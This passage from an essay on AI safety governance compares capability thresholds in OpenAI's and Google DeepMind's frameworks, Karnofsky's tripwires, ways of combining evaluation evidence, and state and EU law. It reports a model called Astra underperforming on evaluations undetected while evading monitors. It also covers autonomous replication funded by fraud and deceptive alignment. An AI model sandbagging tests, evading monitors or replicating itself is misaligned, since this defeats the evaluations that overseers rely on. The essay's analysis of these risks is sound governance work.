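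For OpenAI, a rise in any one area was enough to trigger action. It reasoned that abilities in different areas may not improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them to rise could be dangerous. Someone who relies on a transition marker assumes nearly the opposite, that a single observation can stand for a whole set of abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three main areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development as well.

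OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold in four steps:

1. It runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance.
2. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, considers the scores together with any doubts about the tests.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.
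4. If safeguards are necessary, the group recommends them to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

At OpenAI, reaching a preset score starts an investigation, but the company bases its decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

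*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes this version for giving no details of the capability tests and for not yet specifying the response to a Critical model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific threats that OpenAI can name and measure. His objection is serious because threats that are hard to measure can be just as dangerous.

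### The decision about Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI treated as Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It tightened its controls and paused any work with the model that did not yet meet them. It acted because a test could no longer rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

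OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the matter by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

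This is close to a direct test, since a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding it. Some judgement was still necessary because the definition requires success against "many" such systems, and the public account describes only one browser and one operating system in detail.

OpenAI's response was less clear-cut than its 2025 framework had suggested. The company had written that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing already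 met the company's new security requirements, while much of the rest remained paused.

A precise threshold does not constrain a developer much if the action required after crossing it is vague. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after judging its safeguards sufficient. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company kept its earlier promise, because it had never specified in the framework which safeguards would be enough.

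### Decisions at each stage

OpenAI has since tied its decisions more closely to how it uses a model. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

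During research, OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not rely on the model to behave well. Before letting staff use a model with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. Before a public release, it runs more safety tests, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

These reviews cover how much access a model has, which a capability threshold leaves out. A model that can break into computers is much less dangerous in a sealed environment than on a network, so giving it more access can call for a new decision even if its test scores have not changed.

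OpenAI also wants to move towards safety cases, which are comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risk. Other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

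A threshold policy lets a developer continue until a test shows that the model has crossed the threshold, while a safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable before continuing. A result in the zone of ambiguity would therefore allow development to continue under a threshold policy but count against it under a safety case. The difference is smaller in practice if the developer judges its own safety case.

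### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. When it introduced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the process starts with early-warning tests, which are meant to show that a model is approaching a critical level. The company then uses the results in an overall assessment, in which it systematically identifies risks, analyses the model's abilities and states whether it considers the risk acceptable.

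*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added tracked capability levels, which lie below the critical ones in some areas. Under the framework, reaching a tracked level leads to an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. This gives the company a buffer, and a mistake about a model's exact capability matters less when the response increases gradually. But the company still needs tests that can detect when a model has reached the lower level.

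### The status of autonomous replication

All three companies once had a threshold related to autonomous replication. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted early signs of it as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, and defined those signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. In 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for autonomy in general, based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards.

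In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated a model Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. It did so partly because people would find such a model very hard to control, and partly because the model could probably carry out plans across many kinds of work, from running computer commands to hiring people online. OpenAI was therefore treating replication as a sign of much broader abilities, which is close to the reasoning behind a transition marker.

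In 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research topics, saying that it didn't yet understand the threat well enough and might reverse the move. The new definition covers only replication that doesn't depend on the abilities in OpenAI's three main areas, so a model that spread by breaking into computers would come under cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's first framework included autonomy among its risk areas, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The threshold was a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented computers. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the second version, from February 2025, was organised around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' wishes.

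The companies thus gave replication lower priority just before models became much better at it in laboratory tests. This change is defensible if the most dangerous replicators would need to be good at hacking, which the companies still test for. But a model that pays for its computers with money from ordinary work or small frauds might spread widely without reaching any cybersecurity threshold.

### Tripwires and limit evaluations

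The nearest thing to a transition marker in the policy debate comes from Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, defines a tripwire as a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong safeguards, even costly ones. He proposes six:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
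- helping a state with moderate resources develop far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more effective for the money spent;
- greatly improving the hacking abilities of a state with moderate resources;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws;
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

A good tripwire marks a capability that could plausibly lead to very large damage, even after people have had a chance to respond. Fraud, for example, may not qualify, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents. A tripwire is also unnecessary if the safeguards are quick and cheap, since developers can adopt them early.

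Karnofsky pairs tripwires with limit evaluations, which are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making such a weapon. Anyone designing a test that is easier to run can then check whether a model would have to pass it to pass the limit evaluation. If so, failing the easier test is evidence that the model is below the tripwire.

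A model that passes a limit evaluation may still lack the dangerous capability, because controlled tests differ from the real world. But developers would have no harder practical test to run, so Karnofsky concludes that they should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. Unlike a transition marker, a limit evaluation needs no argument about which abilities the result requires, because the test is almost direct and developers should treat the remaining uncertainty as a reason for caution.

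That rule is probably the most useful part of the proposal. With it, a developer in the zone of ambiguity knows what to do without having to treat the evidence as conclusive. The main weakness is that laboratory trials are slow, as Anthropic's showed. Developers could save some time by designing the task and recruiting participants before a model is ready, but they would still have to wait for people to do the laboratory work.

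### Several kinds of evidence

Researchers who study animal minds also have alternatives to a single marker. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), by Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton, proposes describing an animal's consciousness with a profile of five dimensions: how rich its perception is, how rich its feelings are, how unified its experience is at one moment, how it connects experiences over time, and its awareness of itself. An octopus, for example, might have rich perception but less unity than a mammal, because much of its nervous system is in its arms, and a single score would not show this combination.

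*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, gives a checklist of 14 indicator properties for AI systems, drawn from several scientific theories. It treats a system with more of these properties as a stronger candidate for consciousness. People who disagree about the theories can use the same list and weight the items differently.

A profile of a model's dangerous abilities would show weaknesses that an average hides, such as poor long-term planning in a model that is excellent at hacking. But developers can't tell from a profile alone when to act. They also need a way to combine the evidence, and simply counting results can mislead them badly if the tests share a flaw.

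Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are above a threshold. On any one test, 20% of the models above the threshold and 90% of those below it fail. Now suppose that two tests share a scaffold that makes 15% of all models fail both, regardless of ability. Any other errors are unrelated. The table compares these two tests with one test alone and with two tests whose errors are all unrelated.

| Models that fail | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Chance that a failing model is above it |
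|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| Two tests with the same flawed scaffold | 31 | 649 | 4.5% |
| Two tests with unrelated errors | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |

A second failed test barely changes the estimated chance that the model is above the threshold if it shares the first test's scaffold, but cuts that chance by more than three-quarters if it doesn't. More failures with the shared scaffold can even raise the chance, which is about 9% after ten in a row. If the scaffold worked, a model below the threshold would probably have passed at least one of the ten tests by luck, so ten failures suggest that the scaffold is broken.

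Very different tests can share a flaw. Deliberate underperformance could affect every test that depends on the model's cooperation, from biology questions to hacking exercises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. If a model did this, failing many tests would be no more reassuring than failing one. OpenAI's 2025 framework recommends finding a way to overcome this behaviour or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

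The evidence about Astra's hacking was better than several similar scores would have been, because each part addressed a weakness in another. The new benchmark reduced the concern about leaked answers, and the experts' attacks on real software reduced the concern that benchmarks are artificial. People outside the company can add evidence with different weaknesses. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems on site. They may notice problems that staff have overlooked, but they won't be fully independent if they rely on the same data and tools.

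### Fixed rules and overall judgement

Fixed thresholds have changed what companies do. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The thresholds gave engineers a deadline and a definite task, and these benefits did not depend on measuring danger accurately.

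A fixed threshold can also be wrong, and the developer may find out only when a model reaches it. A developer that kept to a poor test could release a dangerous model because it scored one point below the threshold. Overall judgement can take into account evidence nobody planned for, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is harder for outsiders to check and more easily swayed by commercial pressure.

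Exceptions can weaken a fixed rule too. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more protective than the competitor and announce the change, which would at least let outsiders see when it uses the exception.

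A developer can set a default in advance and use judgement only to depart from it. For example, it could promise to apply stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability, and to remove them only after outside reviewers agree that doing so is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards when they could not rule out a capability. Requiring outside reviewers to agree before safeguards are removed would make it harder for a company to dismiss an inconvenient result.

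### What the law requires

The law mostly leaves the choice of thresholds to developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds in a safety framework, but it doesn't set any capability levels. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined. It may change the framework, but it must publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks.

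These laws make voluntary promises more binding, but may also encourage companies to promise less. A precise threshold is easier to enforce than a general statement about weighing the evidence, so a cautious lawyer might prefer the general statement.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though they can also reflect other factors, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Companies therefore cannot rely entirely on an unexplained overall judgement. But the code cannot supply better tests, and a tier that meets the requirement to be measurable may still be as ambiguous in practice as Anthropic's threshold for biology.

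Companies now describe their legal compliance separately from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a similar document. The law and a company's voluntary policy can define catastrophe differently. California's law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law while remaining below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework.
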